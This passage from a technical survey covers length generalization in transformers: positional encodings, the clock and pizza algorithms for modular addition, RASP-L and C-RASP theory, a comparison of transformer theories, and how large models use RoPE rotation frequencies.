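Gatmiry and colleagues call leaving out positional encoding "a necessary condition for length-generalization on algorithmic tasks". They argue that a model that encodes absolute position can't extrapolate beyond its training lengths, and cite Kazemnejad and colleagues. But that study showed only that a decoder-only model doesn't need an explicit encoding. The T5 bias did about as well as no encoding (NoPE), and NoPE models can still recover absolute positions.

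Sorting itself is a counterexample. When Ruoss and colleagues tested transformers on sorting lists longer than those in training, the best runs scored 91.9% with an ordinary relative encoding and at least 99.5% with each of five randomized encodings, including absolute ones. The model without a positional encoding scored 23.7%, compared with 20% for guessing.

But this low score doesn't show that sorting needs an encoding. These models had no causal mask and filled in all the blanks of the answer at once. Without an encoding, the blanks were identical, so the model had to put the same symbol in each. Always choosing the most common symbol would score about 24%.

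Position coupling and Abacus embeddings also use learned vectors for position numbers, and they extrapolated on addition. The claim is closer to the truth for ordinary absolute encodings. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* argues that position vectors that support arithmetic on positions at length 20 are unlikely to do so at length 50, because no natural representation works for both. Another reason Gatmiry and colleagues omitted the encoding was that it made the learned algorithms harder to interpret in their preliminary experiments.

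### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, had earlier claimed that the same data can produce two different algorithms. They trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, and many of the networks arranged the numbers in a circle, as on a clock face.

The clock algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, so the answer is 1. To add angles, the network must multiply coordinates, which attention can do.

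The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers. If their angles are A and B, the midpoint is

cos((A − B)/2) · (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2))

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the center. For example, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 both give 1, and both midpoints lie on the line at 15° and 195°. The network needs only absolute values to identify the line, and feed-forward networks compute these easily. But opposite numbers have their midpoint at the center, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, even though their answers are 8 and 10. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

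Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart partly by checking whether the correct answer's score depended on the distance between the two inputs, as it does in the pizza algorithm. They also varied how much attention could depend on the input. Networks with nearly constant attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, while those with mostly normal attention tended to learn the clock algorithm. Wider networks switched to the clock algorithm only when attention was closer to normal.

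Later researchers disputed that these were two algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) analyzed groups of neurons together, including those in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs to the first feed-forward layer formed nearly the same flat disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm. The paper concluded that the networks use the same algorithm and that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also found a common method, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

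Whether two networks use the same algorithm can therefore depend on how closely we compare them, especially when they give the same answers. The evidence for two different sorting algorithms is stronger because the models also fail on different inputs.

### Success and failure in hundreds of runs

The addition models with FIRE also varied widely between seeds, but ten runs are too few to show how the outcomes are distributed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained RoPE models with 200 seeds for addition and 250 for counting at each model size. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, with index hints and reversed answers, and were tested on 40-digit numbers. In the counting task, a model given 5 and 9 had to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and test sequences had 60.

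At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that extrapolated well and one that extrapolated poorly. The smallest addition models all failed. A successful cluster appeared suddenly at three layers or at two heads per layer, and its share of the runs then grew gradually with model size. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a continuous measure, so strict scoring did not create them.

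Average accuracy can therefore be misleading. As the counting models got wider, their average accuracy first fell and then rose. The successful runs improved steadily throughout, but the share of runs that succeeded had temporarily dropped.

The same split occurred in a grammar task. The training examples fit two rules for turning a statement into a question: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main auxiliary verb. Only the second rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Of 80 six-layer models, most scored 100% on such sentences, but some scored 0%.

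Evidence from larger models is more limited. Zhao and colleagues randomized the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained it with 80 seeds on news text and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data were questions, some runs scored near 0% on a multiple-choice test because they had not learned the answer format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-weight version did not split this way on the same mixture. The runs started with nearly all the same pretrained weights, so models trained separately from scratch may vary more.

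These clusters make encodings harder to compare. The best score from ten runs doesn't show how often runs succeed, and the average score over three seeds may not match that of any actual model.

### Borrowing length from a related task

Training on a second task can also change how far a model extrapolates. *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting* (Awasthi and Gupta, 2023) trained two-layer models to sort lists of up to 20 numbers. With ordinary training, the models sorted fewer than 1% of 100-number lists correctly, and neither more data nor deeper models helped. The paper then added a task in which the model received a list and one of its numbers, and had to give the next larger number in the list. Accuracy at length 100 rose to 52.4%, and to 92.6% when a tenth of the training lists contained extra repeated numbers.

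The added lists were no longer than the sorting lists, so the benefit came from the task itself. Sorting repeats the step of finding the next larger number, which the models already performed in their second layer. Models that instead learned to identify the less common of two numbers extrapolated worse than models with no extra task. Scaling attention scores with the logarithm of the length, the remedy for dilution described earlier, raised accuracy from 0% to 45.2% without any extra task.

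*Extrapolation by Association* tests whether a model can extend its range on one task by training on longer examples of another. Six-layer RoPE models learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits. They also learned two related tasks with up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking where carries occur. The best models could then add numbers of up to about 32 digits, but not longer ones. Similar transfer occurred between string tasks and between ways of searching a maze.

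Addition did not improve when the 32-digit task was just to copy the first number, so longer inputs alone were not enough. Transfer worked best when the training lengths of the two tasks differed by no more than a factor of two.

Results varied considerably across five seeds, even with identical data. Within a single run, accuracy on 17- to 32-digit numbers kept rising and falling while accuracy on shorter numbers stayed stable, so the outcome also depended on when training stopped.

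In most of the task groups, length generalization transferred between tasks better with RoPE than with NoPE, although NoPE ranked above RoPE when Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models on one task at a time. An encoding that extrapolates poorly when trained on a single task can evidently do better when related training data cover the longer lengths.

The researchers also looked for attention heads that both tasks used, by replacing each head's output with its average and measuring how much accuracy fell on each task. In related pairs, the tasks depended on more similar sets of heads at the points in training when transfer was strongest. The pair of addition and copying the first number showed no such pattern. This suggests that the model reuses a mechanism from the longer task on the shorter one, but the evidence is only correlational. The researchers did not test whether forcing two tasks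 to share heads would produce transfer.

Pretraining on ordinary text had a similar effect. Later pretraining checkpoints of SmolLM-360M extrapolated further after fine-tuning on addition and maze problems, even though the model could not add in this format beforehand and the maze symbols were new to it.

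## Predicting extrapolation from the task

Small changes to a copying, addition or sorting task can decide whether a model extrapolates. A theory that could predict this for a new task before training would save many experiments. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* made an influential attempt at such a theory. It conjectures that a transformer tends to extrapolate on a task if the task can be solved at every length by a short program in RASP-L, a language designed to describe what transformers do easily.

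### Programs that suit a transformer

Each line of a RASP-L program works on the whole sequence at once and corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A line can transform each token separately. It can also act as an attention layer, selecting at each position the earlier tokens that meet a condition and returning the mean, minimum or maximum of some value over them. The language has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Sorting takes only one line, which outputs the smallest token so far that is larger than the current one.

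The strictest rules concern positions. A program can check which of two positions comes first, and it can move one place forward or back. It can't add two positions, halve one or otherwise treat positions as ordinary numbers. A program can therefore find where the current token occurred before and go one place forward, but it can't go back half the length of the input. All other values must be whole numbers that fit in eight bits, so a network can learn any function of one value by memorizing 256 cases.

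The conjecture has three conditions. One transformer must be able to solve the task at all lengths, a short RASP-L program must describe the solution, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits. The last condition is needed because the conjecture is based on the idea that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the data.

RASP-L therefore allows the matching rule for copying, and models trained on sequences of up to 40 unique tokens copied sequences of 50 perfectly. When tokens repeat, matching fails, and the position-based rules require arithmetic that RASP-L forbids. This would explain why copying extrapolates poorly when tokens repeat.

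Ordinary addition breaks the rules because aligning the digits takes arithmetic on positions. Models did no better than chance on sums only five tokens longer than those in training. With index hints, there are programs for writing the answer in either direction, but the one for the usual direction is much longer because it has to trace every chain of carries in advance.

One test of whether this difference matters used 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries (381 + 619 = 1000 is a three-digit example). Most models that wrote the answer in reverse solved these perfectly once their training sums exceeded 40 digits. Models that wrote it in the usual direction did not extrapolate at all, but they did when trained on data in which carry chains of every length were equally common. The third condition predicts this, because a shortcut that handles only short chains does not fit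 such data.

The conjecture also predicted extrapolation better than a rival measure of simplicity, the degree of the polynomial that computes a function. A model was trained to decide whether 20 bits were all 1s, on data in which the last five bits were always 1. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits such data does not depend on those five bits, while the shortest RASP-L program searches all 20 for a 0. The trained model did the same as the program, with 100% accuracy when the 0 was among the last five bits.

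These experiments used learned absolute encoding, which failed in the fixed-distance experiments because its later position vectors were untrained. This time, each training example was placed at a random point in a longer context, so every position vector was trained. Models with RoPE extrapolated less well on the same tasks. The conjecture is based only on the task, so it can't explain that difference. It also doesn't predict how far a model will extrapolate. And because RASP-L has no complete formal definition, failing to find a program does not prove that none exists.

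### C-RASP, a language for counting

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the conjecture into a theorem using a more precise language, C-RASP. Every line of a C-RASP program computes either a yes-or-no value or a whole number at each position. A yes-or-no line can check which token is at the position, combine earlier yes-or-no values, or compare two numbers. A number line can add, subtract, choose between two numbers, or count the positions so far at which some yes-or-no value is true. Counting is the only operation that brings in information from other positions, and an attention head that weights all tokens equally can do this.

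The following program, slightly condensed from one by Huang and colleagues, checks whether a string contains a followed directly by b:

1. before(i) = the number of a's at position i − 1
2. pair(i) = yes if the token at i is b and before(i) ≥ 1
3. pairs(i) = the number of positions up to i where pair is yes
4. answer(i) = yes if pairs(i) ≥ 1

For the string "acbab" it computes these values:

| | a | c | b | a | b |
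|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 |
| pair | no | no | no | no | yes |
| pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| answer | no | no | no | no | yes |

The answer for the whole string is the value at the last position, which is "yes". Line 1 uses local positional information, because it counts only within a fixed distance. A program may also use periodic information, such as whether a position is even. Majority needs neither, since a program can count the 1s and the 0s and compare the totals. Checking whether a string of identical symbols has even length needs periodic information.

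Because C-RASP is fully defined, Huang and colleagues could prove that no C-RASP program solves certain tasks, even with both kinds of positional information. These tasks include parity and a simplified version of the flip-flop task, which is to decide whether the last symbol other than e is b. A program can count the symbols of each kind but can't always tell which came last.

Copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers are also impossible. The proof limits how much information about the first half of an input a program can use in the second half. If each half has N tokens, a summary of the first half of about C·log N bits is enough to compute everything in the second, where C depends on the program but not on N. For example, ten counts of up to 1,000 take about 100 bits. Copying a random string of 1,000 bits, however, requires all 1,000 of them. Addition has the same problem when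 each half contains one of the numbers.

### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

The theorem describes an idealized learner, not an actual training run. For each length n, the learner starts with transformers that have a context length of n, and it is given the correct output for every input of up to n/2 tokens. It keeps only the transformers that produce the correct output for all of these inputs.

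The transformers it considers have finite-precision weights and scale attention scores by the logarithm of the input length to counter the dilution of attention over long inputs. Their position vectors can affect the computation only through the distance between tokens, so the same algorithm runs wherever the input starts. This condition is stricter than requiring the same answers at every starting point.

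From the remaining transformers, the learner picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The complexity measure adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights, but ignores the network's width. It also penalizes large positional attention scores, summed over all distances up to n. This penalty discourages attention between tokens farther apart than any in training. Leftover scores at those distances ruined extrapolation in the fixed-distance experiment without softmax.

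Under these assumptions, Huang and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program with local and periodic information solves the task, there is a threshold N₀ such that for every n above it, the transformer the learner chooses is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens, twice the length it was fitted to. A separate version of the result covers NoPE and requires a program that uses no positional information. A model with learned absolute encoding should therefore extrapolate on the even-length task, while a NoPE model has no such guarantee.

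The proof works because the complexity of the chosen transformers stays bounded, which leaves only a finite number of algorithms. Every wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some finite length. Once the known inputs include all of those lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

The theorem doesn't give N₀ or show that gradient descent on a sample of the data behaves like the idealized learner. Ordinary training doesn't minimize this complexity measure, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialization keeps the positional penalty small in wide networks. If a task has no solution of the required kind, the theorem implies that the learner either fails to extrapolate reliably or needs increasingly complex transformers as n grows, but it doesn't rule out success at twice the training length.

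The predictions nevertheless held up well in experiments. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by simple rules). They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. Models with absolute encoding extrapolated on those 13 languages and failed on the other four, and NoPE models extrapolated wherever a program without positional information existed. The test was somewhat lenient, because the researchers chose each model's settings by its performance at lengths up to 100, twice the training length.

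### How long the training strings must be

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) derives an explicit length threshold C for a narrower class, NoPE transformers that round every number to the same fixed precision. It proves that if two such transformers agree on every string up to length C, they agree on all strings.

Rounding makes this possible. As the input grows, a transformer of this kind passes through a limited series of internal states and cannot return to an earlier one. C is an upper bound on the combined number of steps for the learned and correct transformers. For example, the rules "at least 10 a's" and "at least 11 a's" agree on every string of up to nine letters, so training data within that length cannot distinguish them.

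Henry and colleagues also calculated how the number of training strings trades off against their length. With N random strings of up to K letters from an alphabet of s letters, the error rate on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

error ≤ ρB / (N · a(K))

Here B grows with the size of the networks and ρ = s/(s − 1). The term a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K tries when each try succeeds with probability 1/s. It is a lower limit on how often a random string reaches the end of the series and so shows everything there is to learn. For a two-letter alphabet and C = 15:

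| Training length K | a(K) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00003 |
| 20 | 0.021 |
| 30 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 1.00 |

Doubling the length from 15 to 30 reduces the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of about 19,000. Doubling the length again reduces the number by less than half, so it no longer helps if the total number of training tokens is fixed.

This threshold is a worst case and can be very large. It must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers and to the number of different values the number format can represent, which is about 65,000 for 16-bit numbers. The result doesn't cover majority, because a transformer with fixed precision can't count without limit. Extending it to growing or unlimited precision would be difficult, since Henry and colleagues cite a proof that no general method can compute such a threshold for those transformers.

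One of the two learners they analyze draws random weights until it finds a setting that fits the data, so it is more likely to find rules that a large share of weight settings compute. Zhu and Chiang also measured this share for two tasks besides majority, which were to report the first bit of a string and the bit at a given position. The models again had one layer and log-scaled attention, and the training and test lengths were the same as for majority.

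| Task | Share of weight settings that are correct at length n | Mean accuracy at length 511 |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | does not shrink | 100.0% |
| Majority | shrinks like 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| Bit at a given position | shrinks like 1/n³ | 59.6% |

Finding the bit at position k is hard because the effect of small weight errors grows with k. In these models, each token carries its position j and the square j². A head can attend to position k with the score 2kj − j², which peaks at j = k. If training produces a coefficient of 2.01 instead of 2, the peak moves to 1.005k. This shift is harmless at k = 50, where it is 0.25 places, but at k = 500 it is 2.5 places. Another error can shift the peak in proportion to k². Keeping both shifts small requires one combination of weights to be accurate to about 1/n and another to about 1/n², which together give the rate of 1/n³.

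Zhu and Chiang then changed the model so that the larger error no longer grew with length. The share of correct settings shrank only as 1/n, and accuracy at length 511 rose to 85.1%. This is better evidence for the account than the ranking of the three tasks, because the calculation showed the fault before the model was changed. The evidence is still limited to a single layer with an encoding designed for the task.

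### When the model can write out its steps

The results so far concern models that answer immediately. According to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, writing out steps helps when each step has a shorter program than the whole task. In one format for parity, a marker letter precedes each bit, and the model writes the marker of each 1 along with the running parity. For "a0b0c1d1e0" it writes "+c−d+", where + means even and − means odd. All the models trained this way on inputs of up to 40 bits had perfect accuracy on 50-bit inputs.

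Models did not extrapolate when they instead wrote the last digit of the sum of the bits before giving the parity. In another task, finding the most common token, having models write out steps that would seem natural to a person made extrapolation worse.

With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle perform any computation. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this power remains if the steps must also extrapolate. They applied the idealized learner of Huang and colleagues to each written token. With a fixed vocabulary, extrapolation at every scale is guaranteed only for problems in TC⁰, the class that fixed-depth circuits can solve if their gates can compare sums with thresholds. Standard transformers that answer immediately are also limited to TC⁰, which probably excludes tracking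 five objects through a long series of shuffles.

Parity is in TC⁰, and Kraus and colleagues wrote a C-RASP program that solves it in steps. The model alternates between E (even) and O (odd) until it has written one more token than there are 1s in the input. For 1101, it writes E O E O, and the last token is the answer, odd. The program only compares two counts, so it never has to track its position in the input.

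Harder computations involve two problems that C-RASP cannot solve, copying and finding the latest value of something that changes repeatedly. Kraus and colleagues avoid both by changing the format. They give each memory cell a unique name, called a signpost, so that the model can find it by matching. They also record the old value with each change, so that the model can work out the current value by counting changes instead of searching for the latest one. If a cell starts at 0 and the record contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, its value must be 1, whatever the order. They proved that, with an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any computer program.

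Because the supply of signposts is unlimited, some will be new at test time, which C-RASP doesn't allow for. The proof therefore uses an extension of C-RASP whose programs can compare names without having learned each one. The extension comes from *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to study whether a model can check that a long plan reaches its goal. If every action changes each fact it is supposed to change, the model can check the plan by counting. If an action may set a fact that is already true, the model may have to find the last relevant action, and the guarantee no longer holds.

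Models trained from scratch with ordinary written steps did not extrapolate when computing parity, evaluating logical formulas or tracking shuffles. Signposts and records of changes improved the results. Kraus and colleagues also used these formats in prompts for three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and the models' answers improved. The theorem covers only NoPE and absolute encoding, but Kraus and colleagues expect similar failures with RoPE and ALiBi because C-RASP with positional information can also describe those transformers.

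### Seven theories on the same tasks

C-RASP is one of several theories of what transformers can do, and these theories often disagree. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compared seven of them on 19 tasks, using new proofs where a theory had no known prediction. The tasks included majority, parity, binary addition, bracket matching, reading bits at given positions, and questions about graphs. In another task, induction, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moves to the symbol after it, performing this step one, two or three times.

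The researchers trained causal transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256. They used three model sizes, from two layers to eight, and nine encodings: NoPE with and without a start token, sinusoidal encoding, RoPE, a rescaled version of RoPE, ALiBi, the T5 bias and two other learned relative encodings. With five seeds per combination, there were 135 runs per task. They counted a task as easy if any run stayed at 90% accuracy or above, usually after a correction for guessing, at every size up to 256.

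For 16 of the 19 tasks, the outcomes can be compared with the predictions. The other three involve reading bits at given positions, and the length test limited those to the first 20 positions. Counting the predictions by type gives this table:

| Theory | Main assumption | Correct "easy" predictions | Correct "hard" predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head attends to exactly one token, with a causal mask | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
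| AC⁰ | Fixed-depth circuits that can't count | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| TC⁰ | Fixed-depth circuits that can count | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 |
| C-RASP | Attention can only count | 5 of 7 | 8 of 9 |
| MPC | Many small computers exchange messages for a few rounds | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier tokens to later ones | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| Sensitivity | Tasks are hard if most input bits affect the answer | 4 of 5 | 1 of 1 |

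C-RASP did best, with 13 of 16 correct. However, six tasks turned out easy and ten hard, so always answering "hard" would have scored 10, as many as the star-free theory and more than AC⁰, TC⁰, MPC or BAPO. C-RASP was also only narrowly right that matching one kind of bracket to any depth would be easy, because just one run in 135 managed it.

That run used NoPE with a start token. No encoding was best on every task. Sinusoidal encoding extrapolated when the model had to read a symbol at one of the first 20 positions. Relative encodings extrapolated on one-step induction, where 5 of the 27 combinations of encoding and model size succeeded. None of the seven theories predicts which encoding will work for which task.

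No combination solved binary addition up to size 256. In a separate experiment, a four-layer RoPE model learned only short sums, even when test inputs were the same size as those in training. At larger sizes, accuracy improved with more data and varied widely between seeds, which suggests that training was the obstacle. The version of the task that counted toward this result required the model to write the highest bit first, without index hints, and none of the nine encodings marks columns. The failure is therefore compatible with the success of Abacus embeddings and position coupling.

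The researchers also tested five pretrained models released between 2024 and early 2026, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 17 of the tasks. With reasoning switched off, the models were reliable at size 128 only when they had to detect a single item, such as a 0 among 1s or a particular link in a network. They failed at majority and at reading an item at a given position, which small transformers had learned, but could find a link, which small transformers had failed to learn from final answers alone.

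C-RASP's predictions matched 12 of these 17 outcomes, while always predicting "hard" would have matched 15. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved every task at size 128 except bracket matching, binary addition and one task that combined three bits. The bracket failures may be due to the answer format, which required listing every legal next symbol at each point. In binary addition, 3% to 25% of responses ran out of tokens, depending on the format.

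### Why "hard" was the safer prediction

Across all seven theories, 27 of 34 "hard" predictions about length were correct (79%), compared with 33 of 68 "easy" ones (49%). Part of the gap arises because most of the tasks were hard. "Easy" predictions are also less certain, because training must fail if no weights can solve a task but may still fail if suitable weights exist. They are weaker still for TC⁰, because the theory only sets an upper limit on what transformers can compute, and a task inside that limit may have no solution.

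A correct prediction that a task is hard may also be right for the wrong reason. Four of the theories predict that parity is hard, three of them on the grounds that transformers can't express it. Yet the four-layer model failed even on eight bits, where its accuracy on the training examples was only 50% to 59%. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so a lack of expressive power can't explain the failure. Each run had only 2,048 training steps, and Hahn and Rofin had trained other transformers to compute the parity of 25 bits.

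A "hard" prediction from C-RASP doesn't prove that a transformer can't do the task. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* shows that for one family of retrieval tasks with a difficulty level m, a C-RASP program needs a size of at least about 2^m/m, while a single attention head needs a width only proportional to m. This is because the head can compare a query with a key directly, which a counting program can't do. Transformers forced to attend equally to all tokens also did much worse on many of the tasks.

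The paper uses this gap to explain the one case in which C-RASP wrongly predicted "hard", one-step induction. That case is weaker evidence than it seems, because C-RASP's prediction is about a rule that works at any distance, and the test rarely involved long distances. The strings used four symbols at random, never the same one twice in a row, so a symbol's most recent earlier occurrence was more than 16 places back only (2/3)^15 of the time, or 0.2%. A model that handled only short distances could pass the test at size 256.

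C-RASP wrongly predicted that matching brackets up to a depth of four would be easy, both with one kind of bracket and with two. Four-layer RoPE models learned both tasks at every size when the training and test sizes were the same, but no combination extrapolated from size 32 to 256. Suitable programs exist, so a theory of learning would have to explain why training produced a different solution. Huang and colleagues' complexity measure is a step toward such a theory, but it leaves out gradient descent and most encodings. Sensitivity addresses training, but it applies only to functions of bits.

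Such a theory would also have to take account of how the training data present a task. Small transformers failed to learn to tell whether a network contained a given link when trained only on the final answer. They succeeded at nearly every size when the training data put the question before the list of links and labeled each link as a match or not. One combination of encoding and model size then extrapolated from size 32 to 256.

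## Rotary encoding in large language models

The guarantees for C-RASP programs don't cover RoPE, and in most of the small experiments RoPE extrapolated worse than other encodings. Yet it became the standard encoding for large language models, so predicting how these models handle long inputs requires knowing how trained networks use the rotations.

An attention head in Llama 3 has 64 pairs of dimensions that rotate at different speeds. Pair n, counting from zero, rotates by 500,000^(−n/64) radians per token, where 500,000 is the base. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, calculated that over 32,768 tokens the fastest pair makes over 5,215 full turns, while the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn. By the same formula, 42 of the 64 pairs complete at least one turn over that length.

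### What the fast and slow rotations do

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, examined which rotation speeds Gemma 7B, an open Google model, relies on. A pair of dimensions can contribute at most the product of its query and key lengths to the attention score, so the researchers measured these lengths. The slow pairs had much greater lengths on average in every layer, while the fast pairs mattered mainly in the first and last layers. Value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, had no such pattern, so the rotation is probably the cause. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. Chiang and Yogatama, in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, also found in a controlled experiment that RoPE leaves some dimensions little used.

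The fast pairs let heads find exact positions. Two of the 16 heads in Gemma's first layer stood out for using them. One attended from each token to itself and the other to the previous token, whatever the tokens were. Their queries and keys closely resembled the fixed-distance construction described earlier. Barbero and colleagues proved that a single NoPE head can't produce these attention patterns, because repeated tokens have identical keys.

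Models seem to use the slow pairs to match content, since these pairs' contribution hardly changes when a token moves. Some heads use both fast and slow pairs. One Gemma head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. It uses fast pairs to detect an apostrophe exactly one place back, and probably uses slow pairs to find the start token at any distance.

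These findings contradict a common explanation that RoPE succeeds because it makes attention fade with distance. The score does tend to fall with distance if the query and key point in the same direction before rotation. But if they are misaligned, rotation can bring them together and raise the score. Barbero and colleagues proved that the average score for random queries and keys is zero at every distance. Chen, Lv and colleagues report in *HoPE* that attention in trained models declines with distance only locally and forms a U shape over the input as a whole.

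Even the slow pairs do rotate, however, and over a long enough input they disturb the match. With the original base of 10,000, the slowest pair makes about two turns over 128,000 tokens. Barbero and colleagues therefore tried leaving the slowest pairs unrotated, a method they call p-RoPE, where p is the fraction of pairs that still rotate. They trained models with 2 billion weights on Wikipedia text with a context of 8,000 tokens:

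| Encoding | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.859 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.463 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 |
| p-RoPE, slowest quarter unrotated | 4.441 |
| p-RoPE, slowest three quarters unrotated | 4.530 |
| Fastest quarter unrotated | 4.459 |

Stopping the rotation of the slowest quarter of pairs did no harm, which fits the idea that those pairs carry content rather than position. But the improvement over ordinary RoPE was tiny, and it almost disappeared on a second dataset. The experiment also didn't test longer inputs, where unrotated pairs should help most.

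*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) finds that models rely more on slow rotations when related tokens in the training data are separated by a wider range of distances.

### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

Matching by content and locating exact positions both become harder as the input grows. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) proved in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that attention with RoPE loses its preference for nearer tokens over much more distant ones. It also stops ranking tokens consistently, so a key that scores higher than another at one position may score lower at a different position. In both cases the probability of failure approaches 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

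Wu and colleagues refined this theory by defining two failures that researchers can measure in a trained model. The first is semantic reversal. Suppose a query for "country" scores "France" above "chair" when both keys are at distance 0. If S₊ and S₋ are the scores of the two keys, the margin at distance m is

D(m) = S₊(m) − S₋(m)

A reversal occurs at every distance where D(m) is negative, even though the content of the query and the keys has not changed. The reversal probability is the share of distances in the context window where this happens.

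The second failure, positional insensitivity, occurs when moving a key by one token hardly changes its score. The measure is

g(m) = |S(m + 1) − S(m)| / U

Here U is the square root of the sum of the squares of each pair's largest possible contribution. Dividing by U prevents a head from looking sensitive merely because its vectors are long. The head is insensitive at distance m if g(m) is below a chosen threshold.

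Fast pairs reduce positional insensitivity but increase semantic reversal. A pair that makes less than one turn in 32,768 tokens rotates by less than 0.0002 radians per token, so it does little to distinguish neighboring positions, and the model has to rely on faster pairs for that. But over a long window, the combined contribution of many fast pairs behaves like random noise with a mean of zero, which can reverse the margin.

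A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Let r be the fast pairs' share of U, and suppose the rest comes from one slow pair that always favors the right key. With U = 1, the slow pair contributes √(1 − r²), and the noise from the fast pairs has a standard deviation of r/√2:

| Fast share r | Slow contribution | Standard deviation of the noise | Reversal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 3% |
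| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 42% |

When nothing slow is left, the probability reaches 50%, the limit that Du and colleagues found.

A longer context moves heads toward that limit, because a pair that counts as slow in a short window can complete many turns in a long one. Raising the base delays this by slowing every pair except the fastest. The next table gives the number of pairs, out of 64, that make less than one full turn:

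| Context length | Base 10,000 | Base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 4 | 22 |
| 131,072 | 0 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 5 |

*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) therefore derives a minimum base for each context length. But a higher base leaves fewer pairs to locate positions. The number of pairs that rotate by at least 0.1 radians per token falls from 17 to 12 when the base rises from 10,000 to 500,000. Du and colleagues proved that changing the base can only trade one ability for the other.

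Wu and colleagues used the trade-off to derive a limit on context length. As the window grows, the pairs that still count as slow help less to tell neighbors apart, so the required fast share rises, which raises the lower bound on the reversal probability. Beyond some length M_max, either the reversal probability exceeds a chosen tolerance or g(m) is below its threshold at every distance in the window.

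The limit applies to one comparison between two keys in one head, with fixed query and key vectors, and assumes that all distances are equally likely. It also requires the noise approximation to be accurate enough for the given window, and the two tolerances to meet certain conditions. Unlike earlier theories, it allows some pairs to contribute far more than others, as they do in Gemma.

The theorem therefore doesn't set a maximum context length for a whole model. Heads can specialize, with one using fast pairs to find the previous token and another using slow pairs to match content. Gemma's heads appear to do this. In experiments by Du and colleagues, however, having many heads and layers was not enough to overcome the limitations. Specialization can at least postpone the problem, because with a base of 500,000, the slowest pair takes about 2.6 million tokens to make one full turn. But a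 head benefits only if it relies on the very slowest pairs, and few pairs are slow enough to help at a million tokens.

### Rescaling the fast pairs

If tasks differ in which failure harms them more, adjusting the fast pairs should help, but the right direction should depend on the task. Wu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 49 task settings from nine benchmark sources. They saved queries and keys while the models worked on each task, then calculated how the attention scores would change if the same vectors were at other distances. From these changes they calculated each task's semantic stability and positional sensitivity.

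Because the two scores have different scales, the researchers ranked the tasks on each score and compared the ranks. Reasoning tasks tended to be more vulnerable to semantic reversal, while retrieval tasks with several keys tended to be more vulnerable to positional insensitivity. These labels are relative to the other 48 settings and don't show that either failure caused a model's errors. The two models' rankings were moderately correlated (0.66). The clearest exceptions were three tasks that required finding an item next to another one, which ranked among the most vulnerable to reversal in Qwen but between 34th and 38th in Llama.

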